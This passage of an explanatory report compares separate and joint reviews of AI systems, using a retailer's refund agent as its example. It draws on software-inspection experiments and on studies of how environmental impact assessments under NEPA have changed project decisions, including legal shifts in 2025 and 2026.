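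This comparison overstates how well separate reviews perform, because it assumes that every specialist examines every system. In practice each field has its own intake, which can also miss systems that need review. If each intake has a sensitivity of 0.9 and their errors are independent, the detection rates fall from 0.8 to 0.72 for the security reviewer and from 0.1 to 0.09 for each of the others. The four reviewers together then find the flaw with a probability of 0.79, and the expert behind the shared intake needs a detection rate of only 0.88 to match them. If all four intakes rely on the same misleading answer from the product team, they fail together, and the reviewers' combined probability drops to 0.77.

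### A problem that crosses fields

Suppose each of the four reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing a cross-domain problem, such as the email filter that also rejects honest complaints.

If four reviewers each have a 0.2 probability of noticing a problem, and they miss problems independently, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. But if all four miss the same problems, the probability stays at 0.2, the same as with one reviewer.

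A joint team would examine the filter, perhaps by watching it sort a batch of real complaints. If the team finds such problems with a probability of 0.75 and works behind the same shared intake, its overall probability of finding them is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. This is higher than the probability for separate reviewers, even if they are independent. The team would need a detection rate of at least 0.66 to match independent reviewers, but only 0.22 to match reviewers who all miss the same cases.

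Real reviewers probably fall between those two extremes, because some problems are harder than others for everyone. Suppose half of the cross-domain problems are fairly visible, so that each reviewer finds any one of them with probability 0.35, and the other half are obscure, with probability 0.05. Each reviewer still finds 0.2 of the problems on average, and the reviewers still work independently on any given problem. All four miss a visible problem with probability 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18 and an obscure one with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. Together they find 0.50 of the problems on average, instead of the 0.59 they would find if every problem were equally hard.

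### When reviewers miss the same things

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out this effect for software faults. Every method of finding faults misses some faults more often than others. For two methods, A and B, the average probability that both miss a fault is:

(A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

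The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, negative if they tend to be easy for B, and zero if there is no such pattern. For any two reviewers in the last example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the covariance is 0.0225, so the pair misses about 66% of the problems.

If two reviewers use the same method, the covariance of their miss rates is the variance of that method's miss rate, which is never negative. The second reviewer, for example another generalist with the same checklist, therefore finds fewer new faults than independence would predict, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Reviewers who use different methods may do better than independence predicts, because the covariance can then be negative.

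Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two methods are equally good when applied twice, applying each once works better than applying either one twice. With several such methods, it is best to spread the effort as evenly as possible. These results favour using different methods but not necessarily separate departments, since a merged team could use four methods and four departments could all use the same checklist.

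The formula weights every fault equally. If faults are instead weighted by how often they make the program fail, the same results hold, but a different method may perform best. This is because a method can find many trivial faults and still do little to make a system reliable.

They illustrated the model with an earlier experiment on railway signalling programs. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half of them to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them. Each student then examined two simulated programs, each containing eight faults that the researchers had taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, the results covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues estimated what different pairs would find:

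| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 76.5% | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Two testers | 71.8% | 67.1% | 69.4% |
| One checker and one tester | 80.1% | 82.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although checkers were better than testers on average. In the second program, the two methods complemented each other well. 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, while 81% of the checkers missed another that 28% of the testers missed. In the first program, the mixed pair did best even though the covariance was slightly positive, so reviewers can overlap somewhat and still be worth combining.

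The best pair depends on which faults are present. A quarter of the faults involved rules for labelling a train's route. Checkers missed these faults 70% of the time, and testers missed them 29% of the time. If half the faults had been of that kind, two testers would have found an estimated 80.8% of all faults, slightly more than the mixed pair's 80.6%. That estimate overstates the two testers' result because it treats all faults of one kind as equally hard to find. Still, a retailer that expects most of its agent's problems to be in security may gain more from a second security tester than from a first reviewer in another field.

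Nobody in the railway experiment actually worked in a pair, and it covered only 16 faults. Either method could in principle find any of those faults, which is often not the case in AI reviews. A penetration test, for example, will not reveal that the retailer keeps emails for too long. Including the right specialist should help more with such problems than it did in the experiment.

### The cost of letting any reviewer block a release

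Letting every reviewer block a release adds false alarms, as do the scoring rules that let one field stop a release. If each of the retailer's four reviewers independently blocks 10% of sound releases by mistake, together they block 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how members' errors combine in two organisational structures. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from every evaluator, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. If each of two evaluators approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

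The difference between the two is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is also the probability that the evaluators disagree. A hierarchy therefore rejects more projects, both bad and good, and the better choice depends on whether the projects on which evaluators disagree are worth accepting on average. Sah and Stiglitz point out that giving each evaluator a veto has the same effect as requiring every approval. Four independent departments that can each block approval are therefore a hierarchy in this sense, even if none outranks another.

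Suppose a company considers 1,000 releases, of which 950 are sound and 50 are dangerous. Two reviewers each independently approve 90% of the sound ones and 50% of the dangerous ones, so they disagree about 171 sound releases and 25 dangerous ones. Letting either reviewer block a release would stop those 25 dangerous releases but also the 171 sound ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about seven times as much harm as mistakenly blocking a sound one (171 ÷ 25).

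That ratio will often be easy to exceed, since a leak of customer records could cost the retailer far more than seven delayed updates. A mistaken block also delays an update by only a week if the product team can answer the objection in that time.

The company could reduce false alarms by requiring more than one objection. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed committees in which a project needs approval from at least *k* of *n* members. Raising *k* always makes the committee reject more bad projects and more good ones. They show that a committee should require at least a majority if a project picked at random would lose money and members accept bad projects more often than they reject good ones.

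Their model assumes that all members are equally good at judging every project, which is untrue of specialists. The table applies two rules to the retailer's four reviewers, using the earlier detection rates. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that any reviewer who finds a problem objects. It leaves out the chance that a false alarm stops a dangerous release for the wrong reason.

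| Rule | Sound releases blocked | Security flaw stopped | Cross-domain problem stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks the release | 34% | 85% | 59% |
| Two objections block the release | 5% | 22% | 18% |

Requiring two objections nearly eliminates false alarms, but the security reviewer's objection usually fails because the other three reviewers rarely see the flaw. It would be better to send each objection to a second specialist in the same field, who is much more likely to recognise a real flaw than a colleague from another field.

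Reviewers may also change their standards when they know others will check the same system. In the 1986 model, evaluators who each choose the most profitable standard are stricter when one approval is enough, because nobody will recheck a project they accept, and more lenient when a colleague must also approve it. If knowing that three colleagues would also check the agent lowered the security reviewer's detection rate from 0.8 to 0.7, the four reviewers' combined rate would fall from 0.85 to 0.78. The model does not cover reviewers who fear blame or want to please a product manager, and these motives could matter more.

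The order of the reviews also affects how much work they take. If the reviewers work one after another, a rejection by the first saves the others' time. But the product team then learns about its problems one at a time, and may fix a security flaw and then discover a privacy problem that requires another redesign.

### Experiments on software inspection

In a series of experiments in the 1990s, researchers tested whether reviewers find more defects when they look for different things. Participants inspected requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. Because the researchers had a list of the defects in each document, they could calculate the share that participants found.

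*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) describes an experiment in which each reader in one group looked for a particular class of defect. One reader checked whether data types were consistent, another checked safety properties, and a third looked for ambiguous or missing information. The other groups used a general checklist or read however they liked. The experiment ran twice at a university with 24 participants each time, using a 24-page document about a water-level monitor and a 31-page document about a car's cruise control.

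Readers assigned a class of defect had a detection rate about 35% higher than the other readers. They found more of the defects in their own class and about as many of the rest. The checklist was no better than unguided reading. This counts against a merged review that relies on a general checklist, though the documents contained only software errors, not ethical or privacy problems.

*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested a similar idea on professional developers at NASA. Each developer read a requirements document from the perspective of someone who would later use it, and had to produce something from it. A "tester" wrote tests for each requirement, a "designer" sketched the program's design, and a "user" drafted a manual. While writing a test, for example, the tester had to ask whether another requirement would call for a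 similar test with a contradictory result.

Twelve developers took part in a pilot in 1994, and 14 others in a second run in 1995. Everyone first reviewed one general document and one NASA document using their usual method, then learned to review from a particular perspective and did so with two more documents. The general documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, were 16 or 17 pages long, and had 27 or 29 planted defects each. The NASA documents concerned flight software and had 15 each.

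The researchers did not form real teams. They combined the findings of individual readers afterwards and averaged over every possible team of three:

| Run and documents | Teams using their usual method | Teams with three perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, general | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 79% | 85% |

Only the 1995 differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had improved the second run by shortening the NASA documents, adding training and moving the developers away from their desks and telephones.

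These gains may have come from each reader getting better, rather than from the three perspectives complementing one another. In 1995 the average individual found 24.6% of the defects in the general documents with the usual method and 32.1% with a perspective. If three readers with those rates missed defects independently, together they would find about 57% and 69%, a gain of 12 points. The actual gain was 14 points, so better individual reading could account for most of it. With both methods, the teams found fewer defects than independent readers would have, which suggests that their members tended to miss the same ones.

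Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the usual method first. Years of experience in a role did not predict how well a reader did in it, and some experienced developers said they went back to their old habits. So companies should not assume that a job title guarantees a distinct way of looking at a system.

### Replications

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, summarise nine earlier experiments on assigned reading. One compared two versions of the same technique. The other eight compared assigned reading with an ordinary method:

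| Experiment | Participants | Ordinary method | Did assigned reading find significantly more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 at a university | Checklist and unguided reading | Yes |
| NASA, 1996 | 26 professionals | Their usual method | Yes for teams, except in the pilot |
| Bari, 1997 | 30 at a university | Checklist and unguided reading | No |
| Kaiserslautern, 1997 | 51 at a university | Unguided reading | Yes |
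| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 at a university | Checklist | On one of two documents |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 at a university | Checklist | No |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66 at a university | Unguided reading | Yes |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18 professionals | Checklist and unguided reading | Yes |

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) reports an experiment in Bari that used the same documents as the original Maryland study but found no significant advantage for readers told to look for particular defects, even in finding those defects. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) reports a repeat of the Maryland study with professional developers at Lucent Technologies, which confirmed the original results.

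A meta-analysis that Regnell and colleagues cite found that the effect varied too much across five of these experiments to summarize with a single estimate. One possible reason is that the American participants were more familiar with the notation and with cruise control, which was less common in European cars. If so, readers needed to know the subject before a special assignment could help them. This explanation could not be tested with the data, but it fits the worry that a generalist with a specialist's instructions will not match the specialist.

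All eight experiments mainly compared a guided way of reading with a less guided one. Regnell and colleagues asked whether reviewers reading from different perspectives find different defects, which matters more for combining reviewers.

Thirty fourth-year students at Lund University reviewed either the cash machine document or the parking garage document as testers, designers or users, with ten students in each role. The average student found about 25% of the defects, much like the NASA professionals. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. In each document, the students found 24 defects between them, and all three groups found 10 of those. When one group found a defect often, the others tended to find it too, and this positive covariance makes extra reviewers less useful.

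The study lists which student found which defect, which allows the same comparison of mixed and matching pairs as in the railway experiment. On the parking garage document, two students with the same perspective together found an average of 37.7% of the defects, and two with different perspectives found 37.9%. On the cash machine document, the figures were 39.5% and 40.0%. Mixing perspectives raised the average by half a percentage point at most, compared with more than 5 points for mixing checkers and testers in the railway experiment.

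The most likely reason is that the railway students did different tasks, with checkers reading the code and testers running the program. The Lund students all read the same document after a short course, and they had very little industrial experience. Regnell and colleagues used a simulation to argue that their study could detect fairly small differences between perspectives. But it could reliably detect a difference only when one group's chance of finding a defect was about 20 to 30 percentage points higher than another's. That is a large gap when the average reader finds 25% of defects. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit.

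A real security reviewer and a real ethics reviewer differ far more than two students given different instructions, so the null result is a stronger warning about merged reviews that ask one generalist to think first like a security expert and then like a privacy expert. It is also a warning about software that gives one AI model four sets of instructions, since the model may miss the same problem each time.

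### Do meetings help?

The inspection experiments are also relevant to joint teams, whose advantage in the worked example came from an assumed detection rate of 0.75. In the Maryland study of 1995 and the replications at Bari and Strathclyde, reviewers read separately, then met to combine their findings. The meetings produced no net improvement because reviewers discovered some new defects together but dropped about as many that one of them had already found.

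A company with a joint team should therefore keep each specialist's original findings, so the group cannot lose them. But these meetings only partly tested joint analysis, because the reviewers compared lists instead of examining a working system together, and the documents contained few problems that only a combination of fields would reveal.

None of these experiments compared mixed and single-field teams reviewing an AI system. To make that comparison, a researcher could take several copies of the refund agent, plant faults in some of them, and leave the others sound. Some faults would fall within one field and others would span several. Groups of four specialists, either from different fields or all from one, would review the copies for the same number of hours, with members working separately or together. The researcher would then measure what share of the planted faults each group found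 and how often it raised a false alarm on the sound copies.

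## How often have environmental assessments changed project decisions?

An experiment with planted faults can measure detection, but it can't show whether a company would act on what its reviewers found. Researchers have studied for decades how environmental impact assessments (EIAs) influence project decisions. Their studies suggest that assessments often change a project's details but rarely stop it. But most of the figures are based on participants' opinions, and nobody has measured how many harmful projects developers drop before an assessment begins.

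### How review works under NEPA

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) began with the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969. The act applies when a federal agency carries out, pays for or has to permit a project. For example, a highway agency that wants to build a road across a wetland must first decide which of three levels of review the road needs. The table is based on *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

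| Level | When it applies | What the agency produces | Usual limits | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The agency has found that actions of this type normally have no significant effect | Neither of the documents below, except in extraordinary circumstances | Not applicable | 95% or more |
| Environmental assessment | No exclusion applies, and a significant effect is unlikely or the agency cannot tell | A short study that ends in a "finding of no significant impact" or leads to a full statement | 75 pages, one year | About 4% |
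| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | A detailed study of the effects and the alternatives | 150 to 300 pages, two years | 1% or less |

The shares are rough and vary between agencies. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a 2014 report by Congress's auditors, found that government-wide data on most NEPA reviews were not readily available. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) cites a figure of only 78% for exclusions at the Forest Service. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the environmental nonprofit CATF, puts exclusions at 91% of 31,508 energy-related reviews. The initial sort therefore settles most cases, because an excluded project never reaches the later steps.

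If the road needs a full impact statement, the agency goes through five steps. Ruple and Race describe them as they stood under the rules in force until 2025:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent, which describes the road and the reasons for it and asks the public which issues to study.
2. It writes a draft statement that compares the road with alternatives, such as a longer route around the wetland, and with building nothing.
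3. The public comments on the draft, typically for 45 days.
4. The agency responds to the comments, revises the draft where necessary and publishes a final statement.
5. It issues a record of decision, which names the alternative it has chosen, gives its reasons and lists any mitigation, meaning measures to reduce the harm.

From 2010 to 2017 these steps took an average of 4.5 years, and a quarter of statements took more than six. The two-year limit dates from 2023.

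NEPA controls this procedure but not its outcome. The agency may find that the road will ruin the wetland, say so in the final statement and still build the road there. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A court can cancel a decision if the agency skipped the review or ignored an important part of the problem, but the agency can then repair its analysis and approve the same road again. Lawsuits are also uncommon: from data on 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013, Ruple and Race estimated that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450.

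The people who write an impact statement therefore cannot block a project themselves. In *NEPA is an environmental protection law*, Biber (2026) argues that a purely procedural law can still protect the environment because procedure shapes substantive outcomes. If so, the effect should be visible in agencies' decisions.

### Four ways to influence a decision

An assessment can influence a project in four ways. Studies that count different ones will reach very different totals.

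| Outcome | The road | The retailer's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval reversed | The agency decides not to build the road | The retailer cancels the release |
| Alternative changed | The road goes around the wetland | The agent recommends refunds and an employee pays them |
| Mitigation added | The road gets tunnels for wildlife | The agent can pay at most £50 |
| Project never proposed | Planners expect objections and never suggest the wetland route | The product team never suggests letting an agent pay refunds |

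The first three outcomes each leave some trace, such as a refusal, a revised plan or a permit condition, but a project that nobody proposed usually does not.

### How often did an assessment reverse the decision?

Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, gathered a dozen studies of EIA's influence, mostly from Europe. The most direct evidence on reversals comes from Wood and Jones, who studied 40 British planning decisions in 1997. They read the documents and interviewed planning officers (local officials who advise on whether to approve a project), developers and consultants. They also asked the planning officers what would have happened without an EIA:

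- In one case (3%), the officer thought the decision would have been reversed.
- In 47% of cases, the officers thought the EIA had made no difference to the decision.
- In the other 50%, they thought the decision would have been the same but that the EIA had brought other benefits, such as information for setting conditions.

One reversal among 40 decisions is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 40 decisions were a random sample, the true rate of reversal could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. Even at 13%, assessments would reverse only a minority of decisions.

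The Netherlands Commission for EIA surveyed 14 countries and other jurisdictions in 1996. None reported rejecting more than a fifth of the projects it had assessed, and six reported rejecting none. These figures probably overstate the influence of the assessments, because officials also refuse projects for reasons unrelated to the environment.

Environmental review can reverse a project decision. Construction of the Cross-Florida Barge Canal began in 1964, before NEPA existed. In *NEPA Success Stories*, the first chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that NEPA created, recalls that the council studied the canal and found that the ecological damage would far outweigh any benefits. President Nixon halted the work in 1971. But the cases in the collection were chosen because they were successes, so they cannot show how common such successes are. The canal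 case was also unusual because the council answered to the president and had the White House's full support.

### How often did the design or the conditions change?

Changes to a project are much more common than reversals. The table gives the main results Cashmore and colleagues collected and each study's method.

| Place and year | What the researchers used | Influence on the approval decision | Influence on the design |
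|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1993 | 22 impact statements, 19 questionnaires and some interviews | "Important" in 55% of cases, "very important" in none | Minor changes in 47%, major changes in 11% |
| UK, 1994 | Questionnaires about 30 decisions | "Much" help in 23%, "some" in 60% | Not studied |
| UK, Germany and Spain, 1996 | 18 impact statements | Not studied | Changes in 95% |
| International, 1996 | 324 questionnaires | "Very" or "moderately" influential for 69% of respondents | "Very" or "moderately" influential for 56% |
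| Netherlands, 1997 | More than 600 telephone responses about 100 projects | Changed people's opinions in 68% | Changed the design in 52% |
| UK, 1997 | 40 decisions, through documents and interviews | More than marginal influence in 61% | Developers modified 68% of projects |
| England and Wales, 2002 | Questionnaires from 58 planning officers | "Large" or "medium" influence for 74% | Not studied |

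In the 1997 British study, developers modified 31% of the projects only before they published the impact statement, 16% only afterwards and 21% at both stages. They left 32% unchanged. A researcher who compared only the published statement with the finished project would therefore have missed nearly half of the modified projects (31 of every 68). A study of AI reviews could miss early changes in the same way if it tracked only changes made after the product team submitted its intake form.

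Most of the changes were modest. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that EIA mainly led to "fine tuning" and did not usually affect fundamental choices such as a project's location. A weakness of the one study that reports changes in 95% of cases is that different researchers judged each country's projects. They rated most British changes as major, most German ones as moderate and most Spanish ones as minor. The countries may have differed that much, or the researchers may have used the words differently.

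The international survey led by Barry Sadler supports different conclusions about EIA depending on which answers are cited. Of the respondents, 69% considered EIA very or moderately influential on decisions, and 72% said the same about its influence on the conditions attached to approvals. But only 18% said that EIA always or often avoided irreversible changes to the environment, and only 33% said that it always or often reduced impacts as far as was reasonably practical.

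Unlike most studies, the Dutch study also covered whether the benefits to the decision justified the time and money spent. Respondents saw a large net benefit in 14% of the assessments, a reasonable one in 26%, a small one in 30% and none in the remaining 30%. So although 79% of the projects showed a clear impact of some kind, respondents saw at least a reasonable net benefit in only 40%.

### What public comments changed in the United States

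The studies from Europe rely heavily on people's memories. Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, used the agencies' own documents instead. They examined 108 US impact statements from a 22-year period and recorded what changed during the process and whether the agency credited public comments for the change. They found that comments led to a substantive change in the decision in 62% of cases.

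| Type of change | Statements with the change | Changes the agency credited to comments |
|---|---|---|
| Project alternatives modified | 78 of 108 | 69 of 78 (88%) |
| Mitigation plan modified | 45 of 108 | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| New preferred alternative selected | 21 of 104 | 21 of 21 (100%) |

Two figures in the paper's abstract are hard to reconcile with the rest. The abstract reports that comments led to a new preferred alternative in 11% of cases, but 21 out of 104 is 20%. It also reports modified alternatives in 64% of cases (69 out of 108), but substantive changes of any kind in only 62%. The overall figure should be at least as high as the figure for one type of change, unless the researchers considered some of the modified alternatives too minor to count. The abstract explains neither difference. The safest conclusion is that comments led agencies to choose a different option in between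 a tenth and a fifth of cases, and to alter something in about three-fifths.

The Department of Energy's *“Quiet” Success Stories Illustrate NEPA’s Value* describes examples of both kinds of change. In one, the department had to dispose of tailings, the waste left over from processing ore. After governors, members of Congress, other agencies and the public warned about contaminated water, the department gave more weight to moving the waste elsewhere, and chose that option in 2005. In the other, a 1998 draft statement about Los Alamos National Laboratory did not treat wildfire as a plausible cause of an accident. Another agency's comments led to a correction and to plans for reducing the danger. A large wildfire burned part of the laboratory's land in 2000.

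The Los Alamos case is the more instructive for AI companies, because the draft omitted a serious risk and a reader with different expertise found it. This is evidence for having outsiders read an assessment, whether one team or several wrote it.

An agency's statement that it changed something because of public comments is still self-report. NEPA requires agencies to consider comments, so they have a reason to show that they listened. An agency that had already decided to move a road might credit the neighbours who asked for the move. On the other hand, the study may underestimate the influence of the whole process, because it measures what comments changed, and an agency's own analysis may have changed the project before the public saw a draft. In a newspaper column about the research, Stava, Emerson and colleagues say they wanted to assess critics' claims that public discussion wastes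 time. Their results contradict the strongest version of that claim.

Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, found less evidence of influence. They identified 47 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and could obtain the draft, the comments and the final statement for 27 of them. They trained software to sort every sentence into one of seven subjects, including water, air, habitat and climate change. They reasoned that if agencies took comments seriously, the final statement should devote a larger share of its text to the subjects that worried the public. They found no substantive shift between the drafts and the final statements.

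The two results are compatible. An agency could move a power line away from a nesting site by changing one map and a few paragraphs in a 600-page document, which would hardly change the share of text about habitat. It could also add 50 pages about habitat without moving the line. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the breadth of attention to each subject, not its depth. Stava and colleagues' method is more relevant here because it records changes to the project itself.

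Both American studies cover only impact statements, the highest of the three levels of review. An agency can also influence a project at the middle level, the environmental assessment, by adding enough mitigation to bring the expected harm below the threshold for a full statement. Ruple and Race call the result a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact. The mitigation improves environmental protection, but studies of impact statements don't count it. Since agencies write several environmental assessments for each impact statement, these small improvements could add up to more than the well-documented ones from impact statements.

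### Projects that nobody proposed

The prospect of an environmental impact assessment may influence project decisions more than the assessment itself. A developer who knows that officials will publish a study of a dam's effects may never propose the most harmful site. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that assessments deter harmful projects in this way, but note that the effect would be extremely difficult to measure accurately.

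A hypothetical example shows how much a study could miss. Suppose developers think of 100 projects, 20 of which would do serious harm. Because they expect an assessment, they abandon 15 of the harmful projects, as well as 5 harmless ones that would no longer be worth the cost and delay. Officials then assess the remaining 80 projects and refuse 2 harmful ones because of what the assessments show. Assessment has prevented 17 of the 20 harmful projects, but a researcher who counted only refusals would find that it stopped 2.5% of projects (2 ÷ 80) and might call it a formality.

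The 5 harmless projects are as invisible as the 15 harmful ones, so supporters of EIA cannot assume that deterrence is a benefit. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, examines how much NEPA and similar laws slow construction in the United States. Bagley finds strong evidence that they are a substantial burden, including consistent reports from developers that permitting affects whether and when they invest. But no study reliably estimates the size of that burden, since even a careful comparison of projects omits those that developers altered in advance or never proposed.

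Bagley also attributes most of the cost to measures that agencies and developers take to avoid losing in court. For example, an agency might study an additional alternative it does not intend to choose. The length of an impact statement is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

Deterrence probably matters for AI reviews too, such as when the retailer's product team caps refunds before submitting the intake form. A company that judged its reviewers by the number of changes they demanded would undervalue this deterrent effect.

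### Why the figures are uncertain

The largest weakness of the evidence is that its results depend on the source. In a Dutch government study of ten assessments in 1994, researchers found an effect on the decision in two cases when they looked at the project's documents. They found an effect in four when they also reconstructed how officials had reached the decision, and in six when they relied on the views of the people involved. Ten cases are too few to tell whether participants exaggerated or the documents left out real influence, for example when an official raises a concern by telephone and the developer quietly agrees.

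Wood and Jones found a similar gap in Britain. Where planning officers said an EIA had more than a marginal influence, the summary reports written for decision-makers did not reflect this influence. Another British study, from 1996, found that 80% of planning officers thought EIA had much or some influence, compared with 37% of consultees, the outside bodies that officials consult about a project. A further 36% of the consultees didn't know.

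Respondents may also have a professional interest in the result. More than half of Sadler's 324 respondents belonged to the International Association for Impact Assessment. Cashmore and colleagues quote Emmelin on the field's claim that EIA does good and could do more with better resources: "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" The same caution applies to Meta's statements about its own Risk Review.

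Some of the dozen studies also overlap, so when their results agree, it may be partly because they include the same projects. A British study of 47 projects reused the results of the 1993 study in the table, and a 1995 study of ten public inquiries covered part of the sample that Wood and Jones reported on two years later.

None of the studies that Cashmore and colleagues describe has a comparison group. Wood and Jones could only ask planning officers to imagine the decision without an EIA. The officers may not be able to tell what would have happened, particularly if the law has shaped their thinking for years. Bagley points out that if Congress repealed the permitting laws, officials might still do many of the same things voluntarily or because other laws required them. Some of the changes credited to EIA would probably have happened anyway.

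Governments assess the projects that seem most likely to do harm, so comparing assessed with unassessed projects would not isolate the effect of assessment. A better study might compare projects just above and just below the size at which a country makes assessment compulsory. Some developers would shrink their projects to stay below that size, so the researcher would have to check for an unusual number of projects just under it.

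Self-report and the lack of a comparison group probably make EIA's influence look larger than it was, while leaving out deterrence and early design changes makes it look smaller. The finding that reversals are rare is fairly secure, because even people with a stake in EIA seldom claim to have seen one. It is less certain that EIA caused the changes reported in about half to two-thirds of projects.

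### How accurate were the predictions?

An assessment can change a decision and still mislead the people who make it. Researchers have tested this by comparing the predicted effects of finished projects with the actual ones. Paul Culhane's 1987 audit checked 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third could be called close to what happened without some qualification. Many were vague, which made them hard to refute and not very useful.

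Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact statements focused on numerical, testable predictions. Their accuracy averaged 44%, where 100% means the prediction matched the outcome. Accuracy averaged only 33% when the impact was worse than predicted, which is when decision-makers most needed a warning, and 53% otherwise.

Audits like these can cover only effects that were measured after construction, and well-monitored projects may not be typical. Late design changes are another difficulty. Cashmore and colleagues cite research which found that, in half of cases, developers altered the design after publishing the impact statement. The statement's predictions and promised mitigation may then no longer fit the project that was built. The same problem arises when an AI system changes after its review.

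Officials may not notice a poor assessment. In the 1993 British study, planning officers considered 70% of the statements satisfactory, but fewer than a quarter passed when the researchers applied standard quality criteria. The officers still asked for more information in about 70% of cases, whether or not they were satisfied with the statement.

### NEPA since 2025

NEPA remains in force, but courts and agencies now apply it more narrowly. In 2023 Congress set the time and page limits and confined reviews to reasonably foreseeable effects. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned a planned railway line. A lower court had faulted the impact statement for not examining the effects of other projects that the line would serve. According to the National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape*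 (2026), the Supreme Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The Court held that the agency did not have to study projects separate in time and place, and that judges must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a statement.

The CEQ has also withdrawn the rules it had issued since 1978 on how every agency should carry out its reviews. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the council had no authority to make binding rules, and President Trump told it in January 2025 to propose rescinding the existing ones. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025, and the council made it final in January 2026. Each agency now writes its own procedures with the council's guidance, and many did so in July 2025. In the opinion column *Public comments count* (2026), Will Pattiz complains that these new procedures reduced public comment and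 took effect on the day the agencies published them. An environmental group has sued over the Interior Department's version.

Anchondo and Farah (2026) report in *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cut back its reviews of cumulative effects in June 2026. Cumulative effects are the combined harms of several projects, so they resemble the cross-domain risks that separate AI reviews can miss. Waters (2026) reports in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* that a case argued in October concerns whether NEPA applies at all when an agency renews a hazardous waste permit.

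Congress may go further. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill intended to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects* (2026). The bill would still need approval from the House and the president. Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, reports that it would shorten the time for reviews, and that critics fear it would also make reviews harder to challenge in court. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, considers NEPA already "dramatically weakened".

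All 108 impact statements that Stava and colleagues studied predate July 2025, when the agencies rewrote their procedures. Their 62% figure therefore describes a process in which agencies followed common rules and faced stricter judges. If agencies now receive fewer comments or have less reason to answer them, comments could change a smaller share of decisions. Researchers will need a new sample of statements to find out.

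## What happened when environmental, health and social assessments were merged?

When Congress passed NEPA, it required federal agencies to use "a systematic, interdisciplinary approach" that integrates the natural and social sciences. Over the next four decades, however, practitioners around the world created separate assessments for one subject after another. *Strengthening impact assessment* (Morrison-Saunders, Pope and colleagues, 2014) lists more than 40 kinds, including health, gender, tourism and language impact assessments. Attempts to unite the field also added to the list, which includes three kinds with "integrated" in their names.

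Part of this growth in the kinds of assessment followed the structure of government. Developers usually assess projects, local authorities assess plans and national governments assess policies, often under different laws. People who thought the existing assessments neglected their subject created others. Morrison-Saunders and colleagues also quote a researcher, Sheate, who suspected that people invented tools partly so they could give them new names and claim the credit.

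### The case for putting them back together

Morrison-Saunders and colleagues argue that this specialisation puts impact assessment itself at risk. Separate teams duplicate one another's work and produce reports that nobody combines. Officials struggle to draw a conclusion from them, and members of the public don't have time to read and comment on them all. Governments then see the process as slow and confusing, and cut it back. If the specialists merged their work, the argument goes, assessment would be quicker and clearer, and governments would have less reason to weaken it.

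The proposal is closer to a joint team of specialists than to a merged review by generalists. The specialists would inform one another's analysis. Before they started, a step called scoping would identify the issues that matter for the project, and therefore which specialists to involve. A road across a wetland might need an ecologist, a hydrologist and a health specialist, but no separate study of tourism.

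Morrison-Saunders and colleagues base this case on their professional experience and support it with published examples where they can. They do not compare the results of merged and separate assessments, but they raise five objections to their own proposal and reply to each.

| Objection | Example | Reply |
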